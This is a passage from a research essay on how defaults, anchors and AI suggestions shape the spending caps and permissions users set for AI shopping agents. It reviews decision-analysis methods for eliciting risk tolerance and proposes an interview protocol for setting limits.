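| Bare example | Grey text, "e.g. $200", in an empty box | Hints at what is normal, though she must still type an amount |
| Option | Buttons for $50, $200 and $500 | Saves typing and makes other amounts less convenient |
| "Recommended" label | The same buttons, with "Recommended" beside $200 | Gives explicit advice |
| Preselected default | A box that already contains $200 | Applies without any action, hints at advice, and gives her a starting point for comparison |

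The number can act as an anchor in all four forms. The other effects differ, and they call for different remedies.

### What a default adds to a number

Psychologists usually give three explanations for why users keep defaults. The user may take the default as advice. She may keep it because changing it takes effort, including the effort of working out what she wants. Or she may treat it as something she already has. With a default cap of $200, a lower cap would then feel like a loss of convenience and a higher one like a loss of protection, so loss aversion would keep her at $200. *Default pull* adds a simpler cause, inattention. A user may keep a setting because she never noticed it, in which case she hasn't really accepted it.

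McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein tested the first explanation in 2006. They asked people to play the role of policymakers and choose a default for organ donation. Those who were willing to donate, and who thought others should be, were more likely to make donation the default. Participants also inferred that a policymaker who chose the donor default was more likely to be a donor and to think that people ought to donate.

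*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a replication and extension of earlier work, added a condition with no default, and participants still inferred what the policymaker thought. They saw a default of not enrolling as closer to having no default than a default of enrolling was. By analogy, users may see an agent's default of "ask" as neutral and a default of "allow" as a recommendation.

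Users may read a default as advice when nobody meant it that way. An engineer may have picked a default limit of $200 because it was a round number. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes an experiment by Margaret Neale and three colleagues, who found that people trying to influence someone else's choice didn't reliably use defaults to do it.

*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found more support for the third explanation. Participants imagined that a contractor had fitted their home with 18 light bulbs and was offering to swap them for another type without charging for labour. Incandescent bulbs cost $9 in total, and efficient fluorescent ones cost $54. In the first experiment, 44% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20% when fluorescent bulbs were installed.

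These 190 participants listed their thoughts before choosing. They tended to think earlier, and more often, of reasons to keep whatever the contractor had installed. These lists predicted their choices, but their ratings of how easy the choice was and of what the contractor seemed to want did not. A third experiment, with 126 participants, controlled the order of the thoughts. When participants had to list reasons for the installed bulb first, the default shifted choices by 39 percentage points. When they had to list reasons for the other bulb first, it shifted choices by only 7 points, which could be due to chance.

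The contractor in this story had no obvious expertise in bulbs, so participants had little reason to look for advice. A first-time user has much more reason to think the company knows what a sensible cap is. Dinner and colleagues expect the balance between the three causes to vary by situation.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, about twice the 0.31 that an earlier meta-analysis found for framing effects on risky choices. When people had only two options, making one the default raised its share by an average of 27 percentage points. If that carried over to agents, changing the default for sending email from "ask" to "allow" would change the setting of roughly one user in four.

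Results varied widely around that average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than elsewhere, so they may be powerful on an agent's settings page. Two trained coders also rated how far each default was likely to work through advice, ease and a sense of ownership. Higher ratings for advice and ownership went with larger effects, while ratings for ease made no detectable difference. But the studies rarely varied how hard it was to switch, so this is weak evidence that ease doesn't matter. A company that puts its spending cap five menus deep could still get a large default effect just because the cap is hard to change.

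### When an AI system makes the suggestion

An agent can suggest answers in conversation as well as on a settings page. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after an AI assistant asks clarifying questions like the one about the Lisbon hotel. Each of the 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, with a brief that listed the firm requirements. Half the participants went straight to the assistant's recommendation. The other half first answered two questions, each offering two options with a benefit and a drawback listed for both.

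Every participant received one sound recommendation and two that broke a requirement in the brief, but all three fit her answers to the assistant's questions. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that the participant could install herself, as she had asked, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the brief allowed one.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
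| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions did help, as participants who had answered them asked for changes to suit their tastes in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for the others. But they were less careful, especially about the topics the assistant had raised. When a recommendation had an error on one of those topics, they accepted it in 60% of cases and named the error in 23%. When the error was elsewhere, they accepted the recommendation in 43% of cases and named the error in 37%. Ratings of trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the two halves of the sample, so a company that surveyed its users about trust could have missed the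 difference in how careful they were.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make a topic feel settled, or users may see less need to check a recommendation that is visibly based on their answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the participants who answered questions also received recommendations that matched their answers.

The study measured how people check an agent's work, so it is more relevant to runtime approvals than to the limits users set. In the earlier example of a $200 ticket with a 1% chance of error, being able to check is worth $0.74 to a risk-neutral user who catches 37% of errors and $0.46 to one who catches 23%. An agent that asks a user whether she wants a flexible fare may therefore make her less likely to notice that the fare is for the wrong day. However, the participants had nothing of their own at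 stake, and people may check more carefully when the agent is about to charge their card.

Suggestions can also influence people while they write. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and five colleagues, with 2,582 participants. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote without help. A second group saw an AI model's suggestions for continuing the essay, all favouring testing, and could press tab to accept them. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

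People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so information alone doesn't explain the result.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the side the AI's suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. Most participants who saw the biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced.

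For agents, the closest parallel is a standing rule that the owner writes in free text. Suppose she types "You can buy things without asking" and the agent offers to finish the sentence with "as long as they cost less than $500". The experiments suggest that the offer could influence her even if she deletes it, and that a note saying "this is only a suggestion" may not protect her. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because the participants wrote at length about public issues and repeatedly saw suggestions that contained arguments, whereas a standing rule is one sentence about the owner's own money. The researchers also measured only short-term changes.

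The third study concerns numbers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the same people estimated the percentages again, this time with a prediction from an AI system on the screen. The researchers then fitted a weighted average:

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

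The prediction counted for nearly as much as the expert's own judgment. Its weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when participants had only ten seconds per image. More experienced participants relied on it less, which suggests that first-time users of an agent could rely more on its suggestions. If these weights applied to spending caps and the constant were zero, a user whose own figure was $100 would enter about $275 after the agent suggested $500.

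This calculation probably overstates the AI's influence. Nobody in the study repeated the task without AI, and the system was quite accurate on about half the images. On those images, a careful second look would have moved some estimates towards the truth, and so towards the prediction, even if participants had ignored the AI.

The advice also made estimates more accurate. Without time pressure, it reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Yet in 38 of 560 cases, or 7%, a wrong prediction led a participant to abandon a correct judgment about whether a sample passed the 25% threshold for a DNA test. In 29 cases, a correct prediction led a participant to correct a wrong judgment. Rosbach and colleagues could count these cases because each image had a right answer, which a spending cap does not. A shift towards a suggested $500 could therefore be an improvement or a mistake.

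### A test of suggested limits

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the limit an agent suggests to its user, though some come close. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for eight situations, such as paying a small, necessary fee of under $40. The researchers told them there were no right or wrong answers, and varied the design of the permissions instead of a suggested answer. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) varied whether an agent needed approval to send messages. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) looked at what influences people's decisions to share data with agents, and included some requests for data the agent didn't need.

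The best substitute evidence comes from online gambling, where customers can limit how much they deposit. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Applying behavioural insights to design better safer gambling tools* (2021) reports a trial that replaced the usual menu of amounts, which included high ones, with either an empty box or a menu of lower amounts. Limits were 46% lower with the empty box and 45% lower with the lower amounts than with the usual menu.

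The trial resembles a spending cap more closely than the laboratory studies do, because real customers were limiting their own future spending. However, the owner of an AI agent is trying to restrain a machine rather than herself. Only 4% of customers used the tool, and they may not have been typical. The Behavioural Insights Team estimated that a customer who would normally deposit £445 over 30 days would deposit £360 after seeing the empty box and £426 after seeing the lower amounts, but both differences could be due to chance. The full report calls the lower limits "arguably, more in line with their preferences", but the trial did not independently measure customers' preferences.

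An experiment on agents could help explain how suggested amounts affect the spending caps users set. Researchers would randomly assign new users of a shopping agent, spending their own money, to one of nine versions of the cap question. One version would have an empty box. Six would show either $50 or $500 as a bare example, a recommendation or a preselected default. The last two would show $50 or $500 with a truthful note that a computer had picked one of the two amounts at random. If the random $500 raised caps as much as the recommended $500, users would be responding to the number and not to the advice. Making some users retype the default before continuing would show how much of its effect comes from saving effort.

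A comparison between two groups needs about 230 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, the size of the effect in the Bologna experiment on annoying sounds. Testing whether a "recommended" label widens the gap between the $50 and $500 groups by that much needs twice as many people per group, because it compares two differences. Nine groups of that size would require over 4,000 users, which is a lot for a university but not for a company with millions of customers.

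The experiment would also have to find out which caps suited people. After a month, the researchers could show each user what the agent had bought and where it had stopped, then ask them to enter a new cap in an empty box. If the groups' new caps converged, the change in each group's caps would show how far the first screen had shifted them from what suited its users. If the new caps still differed, the suggestion would have had a lasting effect, though some users might have grown used to the cap they had.

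### Remedies and their costs

The gambling trial is a good argument for an empty box, but in a later experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, 10% of people who saw an optional empty box for a deposit limit left it blank. When a user leaves an agent's cap blank, the agent can treat that as no cap, as a cap of zero or as a reason not to start, so the company has still chosen a default. Requiring an answer would remove the blanks, but some users would give up on the setup and others would type any number that let them continue.

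A wide range of options, say from $20 to $5,000, would suit more users than three buttons and still save them typing. But it would show everyone high numbers, and in the gambling trial, removing high numbers was what lowered the limits. A user with no view of her own may also pick an amount near the middle of whatever range the company chose.

Random order works better for "allow", "ask" and "never" than for amounts of money, which are hard to read out of sequence. If people favour the first option, shuffling spreads that advantage evenly across the three, but it doesn't help any one user, whose setting still depends on which option she saw first. Shuffling may be most useful as a test, because it lets a company measure how often the order changes the answer.

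Showing a user the consequences of a cap gives her more to judge than a dollar amount. Suppose she makes 30 purchases a month, four of them over $100, and the agent gets 1% of purchases wrong. The page could show that with a $100 cap, the agent would interrupt her four times a month and make about one wrong purchase under $100 every four months. She may well have a view on that tradeoff even if she has none on the cap. But a new user has no purchase history, so the company would have to use other people's. The wording of the consequences also raises all the framing problems again.

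Another remedy is to ask for the user's own figure before showing a suggestion. The pathologists did this and still gave the AI nearly equal weight, so it is at best a partial protection. It does record both numbers, so the user can see how far she has moved. But it requires a second question, and her first answer may be little more than a guess that she then feels bound to defend.

The light-bulb experiments suggest a stronger version, in which the user lists reasons against the suggestion before deciding. This nearly removed the effect of the default, but it did so by pushing people toward the other option. People who listed the reasons for one bulb first were more likely to choose it, so a page that opened with the reasons for a low cap would probably lead users to set lower caps. Extra steps can also discourage people from setting a limit at all. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Remote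 Interventions* (2022) found that fewer people set deposit limits when commitment devices were added. Those who did chose lower amounts, perhaps partly because the less cautious customers had dropped out.

When a system has asked clarifying questions about parts of a recommendation, users check those parts less, so Zheng and colleagues propose that the system check them more carefully. This takes no effort from the user, unlike their other proposal, which is to ask her after the recommendation to compare it with her requirements. They haven't tested either proposal.

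### The case for suggesting an answer

A novice may not know enough to answer. She can't tell whether a $200 cap will stop the agent twice a day or twice a year, but the company can. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help users construct preferences. It describes a study in which people answered questions about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline. Those without a settled preference about a feature could see more information about it and then state a preference. The researchers counted any preference stated then as successfully formed. The study shows that information helps people answer, but a shopper who merely repeated what she had just read would also count as a success.

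Suggestions also reach people who would never open a settings page. Only 4% of gamblers used the deposit tool, so even an excellent empty box could protect few of them. The Behavioural Insights Team later recommended default deposit limits for everyone, which can protect gamblers who make no choice. This is compatible with its recommendation of an empty box, which can avoid steering gamblers who do choose a limit.

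*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the agent OpenClaw, recommends that agents start with a spending ceiling and narrow access, which users can then widen. The study offers no evidence that a narrower default would have prevented any particular incident.

There is still a good reason to set the default cap low. If it is too low for the owner, the agent will interrupt her at the first hotel booking and she can raise it, whereas nothing will draw her attention to a cap that is too high until the agent makes an expensive mistake.

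## How decision analysts elicit risk tolerance

A decision analyst measures a client's risk tolerance, R, by asking her to compare simple gambles and finding the value of R that would explain her answers. If she followed expected utility theory exactly, every method would give the same R. In practice the methods disagree, often in predictable ways, because each has its own bias.

| Method | Example question | Main known problem |
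|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | What sure amount is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing? | People overvalue certainty |
| Probability equivalent | What chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, is as good as a sure $50? | People treat the sure $50 as theirs to lose |
| Price list | In each of these ten rows, which gamble do you prefer? | The amounts and layout influence the answer |
| Trade-off | What prize would make these two gambles equally good? | Each answer feeds into the next question |
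| Howard's question | What is the most you would play for, with an even chance of winning it or losing half of it? | Loss aversion looks like a low R |

### Certainty and probability equivalents

To find a certainty equivalent, the analyst offers the client a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, and varies the sure amount until the client finds the two equally good. If she says that $38 is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing, her risk tolerance, R, is $100. An analyst who wants the whole utility curve then uses that answer in new questions, asking the client to value an even chance of $38 or nothing and an even chance of $100 or $38.

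In *Lottery Equivalents*, McCord and de Neufville (1986) object that this chaining passes any bias in one answer on to the next and can magnify it. The curve also depends on which probability the analyst uses, which shouldn't matter under expected utility theory. They link this to the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue sure outcomes relative to risky ones. A client who overvalues certainty will accept a low sure amount and look more cautious than her utility curve alone would make her. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found that expected utility theory performed well when outcomes were far from certain but failed near certainty for about 40% of participants.

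To find a probability equivalent, the analyst fixes the sure amount and varies the odds. A client with an R of $100 should find a sure $50 as good as a 62% chance of $100. If she requires an 80% chance, her R is $36.

The two methods should agree. If a client says $40 is as good as an even chance of $100, she should later answer "50%" when asked what chance of $100 is as good as $40. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, ran this test in four experiments, asking the questions in both orders, and found serious inconsistencies in all four. Distorted probabilities alone can't explain them, because a client who treats 50% as if it were 42% should do so in both questions.

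The preferred explanation is that people's reference point shifts. When the question fixes the sure amount at $50, people start to think of the $50 as theirs. They then see the gamble as a chance to gain or lose $50, and loss aversion makes them demand better odds.

### Price lists and Howard's question

A price list collects many choices on one page. The best-known list, published by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in 2002, has ten rows. Each row offers a choice between a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. For both gambles, the chance of the higher payment rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person switches from the safer gamble to the riskier one at the fifth row, and more cautious people switch later.

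Lists are quick and need no analyst, but people may tend to switch near the middle, and some switch back and forth, which no single R can explain. The small stakes are a bigger problem for anyone setting a spending cap. People with an R of $100 and people with an R of $250 would both switch after the fourth row, because $3.85 is tiny compared with either R. Someone who picks the safer gamble in six rows must have an R between about $1.90 and $3.40. With an R of $3, the formula implies that she should pay $186 to avoid a 1% risk of losing $200. A list for a shopping agent would therefore need amounts as large as the agent's purchases.

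Howard's question, introduced with Smith's definition of R, can use stakes of any size. The analyst raises the bet until the client refuses to play. With exponential utility, the exact break-even bet is a win of 0.96R against a loss of half that, so treating the win as R underestimates R by only about 4%. The possible loss is a larger problem. A client with a straight utility curve who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would be indifferent to every such bet. Her answers would depend on small doubts, and the analyst would learn nothing about curvature from them.

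### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996) presents a method that works even if the client misjudges the odds. In one experiment, participants compared two investments whose payoffs depended on an election. The common investment paid 80,000 marks if candidate 1 won and 100,000 if candidate 2 won. The new one paid 10,000 if candidate 1 won, and participants said how much it would have to pay if candidate 2 won for the two investments to be equally good.

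A group of finance researchers answered 215,000 on average. The questionnaire then put each person's own answer in place of the 100,000 and asked again, and the average rose to 345,000. Suppose one person gave these two answers, and let p be the probability she assigns to candidate 2. In thousands of marks, her answers imply

p·(u(215) − u(100)) = (1 − p)·(u(80) − u(10))

p·(u(345) − u(215)) = (1 − p)·(u(80) − u(10)).

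The right-hand sides are the same, so the steps from 100 to 215 and from 215 to 345 add equal utility, whatever p is. The average answers to two further questions were 503 and 709. The steps grew from 115 to 206, so each extra mark added less utility than the one before.

The method also works if she gives a 50% chance a weight of 42%, as long as she does so every time. Both options are risky, so the certainty effect doesn't arise.

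Wakker and Deneffe compared the trade-off method with the older ones in two experiments, one using money and the other using years of life after surgery. They took the outcomes to which the trade-off method gave utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and asked subjects for the probability equivalent of each. Under expected utility theory, each answer should have equalled that outcome's utility.

| Utility by the trade-off method | Average probability equivalent, money | Average probability equivalent, years of life |
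|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Judging by the probability equivalents, participants were much more cautious about years of life than about money, but the trade-off method gave similar curves for both. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that departures from expected utility, such as the certainty effect, caused the extra caution. If the same is true of an agent's users, a probability question could exaggerate how differently they value money and, say, lost files.

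### Correcting biased answers

An analyst can correct the client's answer instead of changing the question. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose formulas for doing this when the analyst can't work through the biases with the client. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) set out the formulas with typical values from earlier research.

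The correction assumes that people replace a probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Typical values of γ are 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. Losses also count λ times as much as gains, where λ is typically 2.25. Utility is scaled so that the gamble's best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. If the client treats every outcome of a certainty-equivalent question as a gain, the utility of the sure amount is then w⁺(p), the weight for gains, instead of p, the probability of the best outcome.

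For a probability equivalent, she takes the sure amount as her reference point. If its utility is u, the gamble offers a gain of 1 − u or a loss of u. She is indifferent when

w⁺(p)·(1 − u) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·u,

where w⁻ is the weight for losses, and therefore

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)).

The client who wanted an 80% chance of $100 before giving up a sure $50 has a utility of 0.80 for the $50 and a risk tolerance, R, of $36 if no correction is made. The correction lowers the utility to 0.51 and raises R to about $1,000, which makes her nearly risk-neutral for bets of this size.

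In an experiment by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, the corrections removed the disagreement between certainty and probability equivalents. The 2005 study used five methods to ask 65 economics students about health. Prospect theory again did better than expected utility when one option was certain, but not when both were risky. Andreoni and Sprenger's data support the correction less. They strongly contradict prospect theory's account of probability weighting and are better explained by a direct preference for certainty.

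The corrections also use average values, which may not fit the person answering. If the client in the example weighs losses and gains equally, her corrected R is $58 instead of $1,000. A company could reasonably use the formulas to study its users as a group, but using them to set one person's limit would be rash.

### One user, two values of R

Suppose the owner of the shopping agent accepts an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50, but refuses an even chance of winning $120 or losing $60. These answers to Howard's question put her R at about $100, or slightly more. She also says that an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $45 to her, which implies an R of about $250. With an R of $100, she would have said $38. A 1% risk of losing $200 is as bad for her as a sure loss of $6.19 if her R is $100, or $3.05 if it is $250.

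After checking that she understood both questions, an analyst would look for a reason why the two estimates differ rather than simply average them. The obvious one is that only the first question involved a loss. To test this, the analyst can remove the loss from the bet by asking, "You have just received $50. Would you keep it, or swap it for an even chance of $150 or nothing?" Each outcome is $50 higher than in the $100 bet, and with exponential utility an extra $50 shouldn't change her attitude to the risk. If her R is $100, the gamble is worth $49 to her, so the choice should be a toss-up. If her R is $250, it is worth $64 and she should gladly swap. If she does swap, her reluctance to accept the larger bet probably came from loss aversion.

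The analyst then shows her the conflict and asks which answer she wants to keep. She might decide that losses deserve extra weight because her budget is tight. The lower R is then the better guide, since an agent's mistakes cost her money. Or she might decide that $50 should count the same however the question describes it, and revise her first answer.

It could also help to ask about the agent itself, such as whether she would pay $4.50 extra for a refundable ticket if there is a 1% chance that the agent books the wrong $200 ticket. She should if her R is $100, but not if it is $250. But with the typical values above, a 1% chance of a loss counts as about 4%, so even a person with a straight utility curve might pay up to $7.93. The analyst can ask again about 100 tickets, for which the refundable fares would cost $450 extra in total and mistakes would cost about $200 on average. If she still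 wants to pay, she is still cautious when the odds are easier to grasp.

It may not be worth settling which R is right. With the earlier assumptions of a 60% catch rate and $0.50 of attention per question, and errors in 1% of purchases, her best cap is $61 if R is $100 and $72 if R is $250. Choosing the wrong cap would cost her at most about 13 cents on any purchase. The choice matters more if the agent errs in only 0.1% of purchases, which raises the caps to $224 and $367. Using $367 when her R is really $100 could then cost her the equivalent of $1.74 on a purchase just under the cap, while using $224 when her R is really $250 would cost at most 28 cents. If she can't choose between her answers, the lower cap is safer.

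### Building a limit with the user

In this example the analyst does more than measure R, because the owner may form a new view during the meeting. Gregory and colleagues want survey designers to build values with respondents, and have set out how to do this for environmental damage.

Decision analysts recommend four steps. The analyst first works with the people affected to list everything they value about the problem. The participants then score the possible outcomes for each item, such as the number of dead fish on a beach, and say how much each item matters compared with the others. Next, the analyst combines these judgments into a total. Finally, the analyst varies the judgments to see which ones change the result. The analyst also checks for consistency throughout. If someone says that one improvement is twice as good as a second, and the second four times as good as a third, the analyst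 asks whether the first is eight times as good as the third.

Gregory and colleagues also want to separate facts from values. A resident can say how much a clean beach matters to her without understanding the chemistry of the spill. The same principle supports having the company supply the agent's error rate. They also want a method that can exclude irrelevant considerations. If the owner wants a low cap because she dislikes the company's chief executive, the interview should at least reveal that reason so that she can decide whether it should affect her limit.

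Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, call for a "building code" for preferences, a set of guidelines to protect against known faults in how people construct them. They say the code should depend on whether the measurement is for design or prediction. A company that wants to predict which purchases the owner will approve on her phone should ask her under similar conditions, including the hurry and the small screen. If the company is helping her design a rule for the next year, it should slow her down and show her what she might otherwise overlook. The two interviews could produce different caps even if both are done correctly.

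### A protocol for a shopping agent

The agent's software could run an interview based on these ideas during setup. The figures below are invented, except for the caps, which are calculated from the owner's two values of R.

1. Objectives come before numbers. The system asks what she wants from the agent and which losses would be worst. She wants fewer chores, wouldn't much mind a wrong pair of shoes, and would never forgive the loss of her family photographs. The photographs get a "never" rule.

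2. The system describes the consequences of different caps, using the agent's measured error rate, in more than one unit. Mellers, Schwartz and Cooke (1998), in *Judgment and Decision Making*, give an example of why the unit matters. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mining in the United States became safer per ton of coal but more dangerous per employee. An agent's record could likewise improve per purchase while its mistakes per month increased, because it was buying more.

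3. Questions start from both ends of the range. The system begins with a $10 purchase and goes up until she wants the agent to ask, which happens at $80. Later it begins with a $1,000 purchase and comes down until she no longer wants it to ask, which happens at $150. The system records a range of $80 to $150, since a single number would hide the influence of the starting point.

4. A second method checks the first. The system asks about gambles with stakes similar to her purchases, and calculates caps from her answers. With errors in 1% of purchases and $0.50 of attention per question, her two values of R give $61 and $72.

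5. Reconciliation follows if the results disagree, as they do here. A cap of $100 would make sense if an interruption cost her between $0.74 and $1.02. The system asks whether she would pay about a dollar to avoid one. She says she would on a working day, so the $0.50 was too low for her and she settles on $100.

6. Test cases show her what the cap would do. The agent would book a $90 nonrefundable room without asking, but would stop before buying a $140 coat that she could return. She finds this the wrong way round, so she sets a lower cap for nonrefundable purchases and a higher one for goods she can send back.

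7. A review date prevents the limit from outliving its reasons. After a month, or sooner if a new model changes the error rate, the system asks again before showing her the old cap.

The order matters because an early number can anchor the answers that follow. The test cases are probably the most useful step for the least effort, since the owner may find a hotel room easier to judge than a coin flip. They also revealed that she cared whether she could get her money back, a preference that R cannot represent.

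### Evidence that structured help works

Nobody appears to have tested this protocol on users of AI agents. The closest large body of evidence comes from medicine, where decision aids often include a values clarification exercise. A patient might rate how much she cares about avoiding surgery and about avoiding long-term medication, then see which treatment fits her ratings.

In *Clarifying Values* (2021), Holly Witteman and colleagues reviewed 33 articles that tested 43 methods for clarifying patients' values, and combined the results of the randomized trials. Explicit exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by 4 percentage points. They also reduced decisional conflict (how uncertain and poorly supported patients felt about the choice) by 0.20 standard deviations. Multicriteria decision analysis, which scores each option on several goals and weights the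 goals, did better than other methods at matching choices to values. It is also the closest to the method Gregory and colleagues recommend.

These benefits are modest, and the first is hard to interpret if the exercise influences both the values a patient states and the treatment she chooses. The two could then agree more closely without either better reflecting what she cared about beforehand. Still, the results are a reason to include an explicit exercise, particularly one that breaks the decision into parts.

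Clients may also be more willing to accept utility elicitation when analysts point out their inconsistencies and encourage them to revise their answers, according to research cited by Wakker and Deneffe.

### Burden, chained errors and influence

The most obvious objection is that few people will sit through an interview to set up a shopping agent. Wakker and Deneffe's experiments took about 20 minutes per person. In the experiment on years of life, they discarded the answers of nine of the 54 participants because those nine had broken basic consistency rules, left questions blank or been unable to answer. Most participants were students or doctors taking courses in decision theory or psychology, so ordinary users would probably struggle more.

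A shorter interview could skip the gambles when the answers would hardly change the cap, as with the owner's agent at a 1% error rate, and keep the objectives, a few test cases and the review date. The full interview makes more sense for an agent that can move thousands of dollars.

In the trade-off method, each answer becomes part of the next question, so errors accumulate. If the errors are independent and equally large, the error in the ninth value is about three times the error in the first. Analysts can check the sequence by repeating it with different fixed amounts, but this takes more questions. The protocol includes a direct question about the cap as well as a calculation of it, so an early mistake about gambles can't determine the result by itself.

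The protocol will also influence the values it is meant to bring out. Gregory and colleagues admit that "every value elicitation method affects the values being elicited", and that they can't know exactly how theirs would. They argue in its defence that the analyst records every step, so others can see what people considered. For an agent, the company could keep the questions, the figures it showed and the answers the user revised, and let the user inspect them alongside the final cap.

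Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately tried to make people answer the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Participants learned how many points a delivery vehicle earned or lost for each event in a simple game, then compared short stretches of its route. One preference model assumes that people favour the stretch that earned more points, while another assumes that they favour the stretch with better decisions, even if the reward comes later.

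In groups of ten, people trained to follow either model gave answers that fitted it better. When others learned a model in one game and then moved to a different game, the training in counting points carried over, but the training in judging decisions did not, probably because the calculations had tired them out. Changing the wording of the question also had some effect. In groups of nine, people asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" gave answers closer to the points model than those asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path showed better decision-making had no clear effect.

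An algorithm doesn't always learn more from answers that fit a model better. In the original game, people whom the researchers had trained to count points gave answers that fitted that model well, but the algorithm learned comparatively poorly from them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves. They had set the points, so they could compare the results with the true goals. A shopping agent's owner has no official score for a wasted evening or a wrong ticket. If a lesson in expected utility leads her to change her $45 to $38, her answers will be more consistent, but nobody can tell whether she has expressed an old preference more accurately or formed a new one.

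Language models make long interviews cheaper, which partly addresses Gregory and colleagues' worry that skilled analysts are scarce. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had models question people about their preferences in recommending content, judging moral cases and checking email addresses. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote or examples they labelled. Participants also said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't anticipated.

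Those considerations could be what a first-time user needs, but the model also determines which ones come up. An interviewer that mentions fraud before convenience may produce lower caps than one that mentions convenience first. A company could measure this by randomly varying the order and the starting amounts across users, then comparing their caps after the reconciliation and the test cases. If the caps still depended on the order or the starting amount, the later steps would have failed to correct for them.

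## Written instructions, past choices or broad risk classes

Most users would probably skip a long interview, so an agent may have to learn their attitude to risk with less effort from them. A user could write an instruction in her own words, the agent could study her past choices, or she could answer one broad question that places her in one of a few risk classes, such as "cautious" or "average".

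### A prompt against thirteen choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with past choices. Their 267 American subjects each chose between two lotteries 13 times. Each subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them, and could look back at the 13 choices while writing it. Later, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. For each subject, the researchers set up two agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the subject's earlier choices and the other received the prompt. Both agents then predicted the new choices.

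Subjects' bonuses came from a lottery that either they or an agent had picked, which gave them a reason to take every task seriously. They didn't know that the researchers would compare the agents' choices with the subjects' own later choices, so they had no incentive to make those later choices match their prompts.

| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
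| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard formula fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The agent predicted decisions more accurately from past choices than from the prompt. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it is less than half a decision in 13. With the full record of choices, the agent got only about one more prediction in 13 right than with no information. The formula in the last row, an expected utility model with one number for each person's risk aversion, did about as well as Claude, so a newer language model probably couldn't predict much better from the same choices.

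Two choices were enough to do as well as the prompt if they were difficult, but not if one lottery was clearly better, presumably because nearly everyone answers such easy choices the same way.

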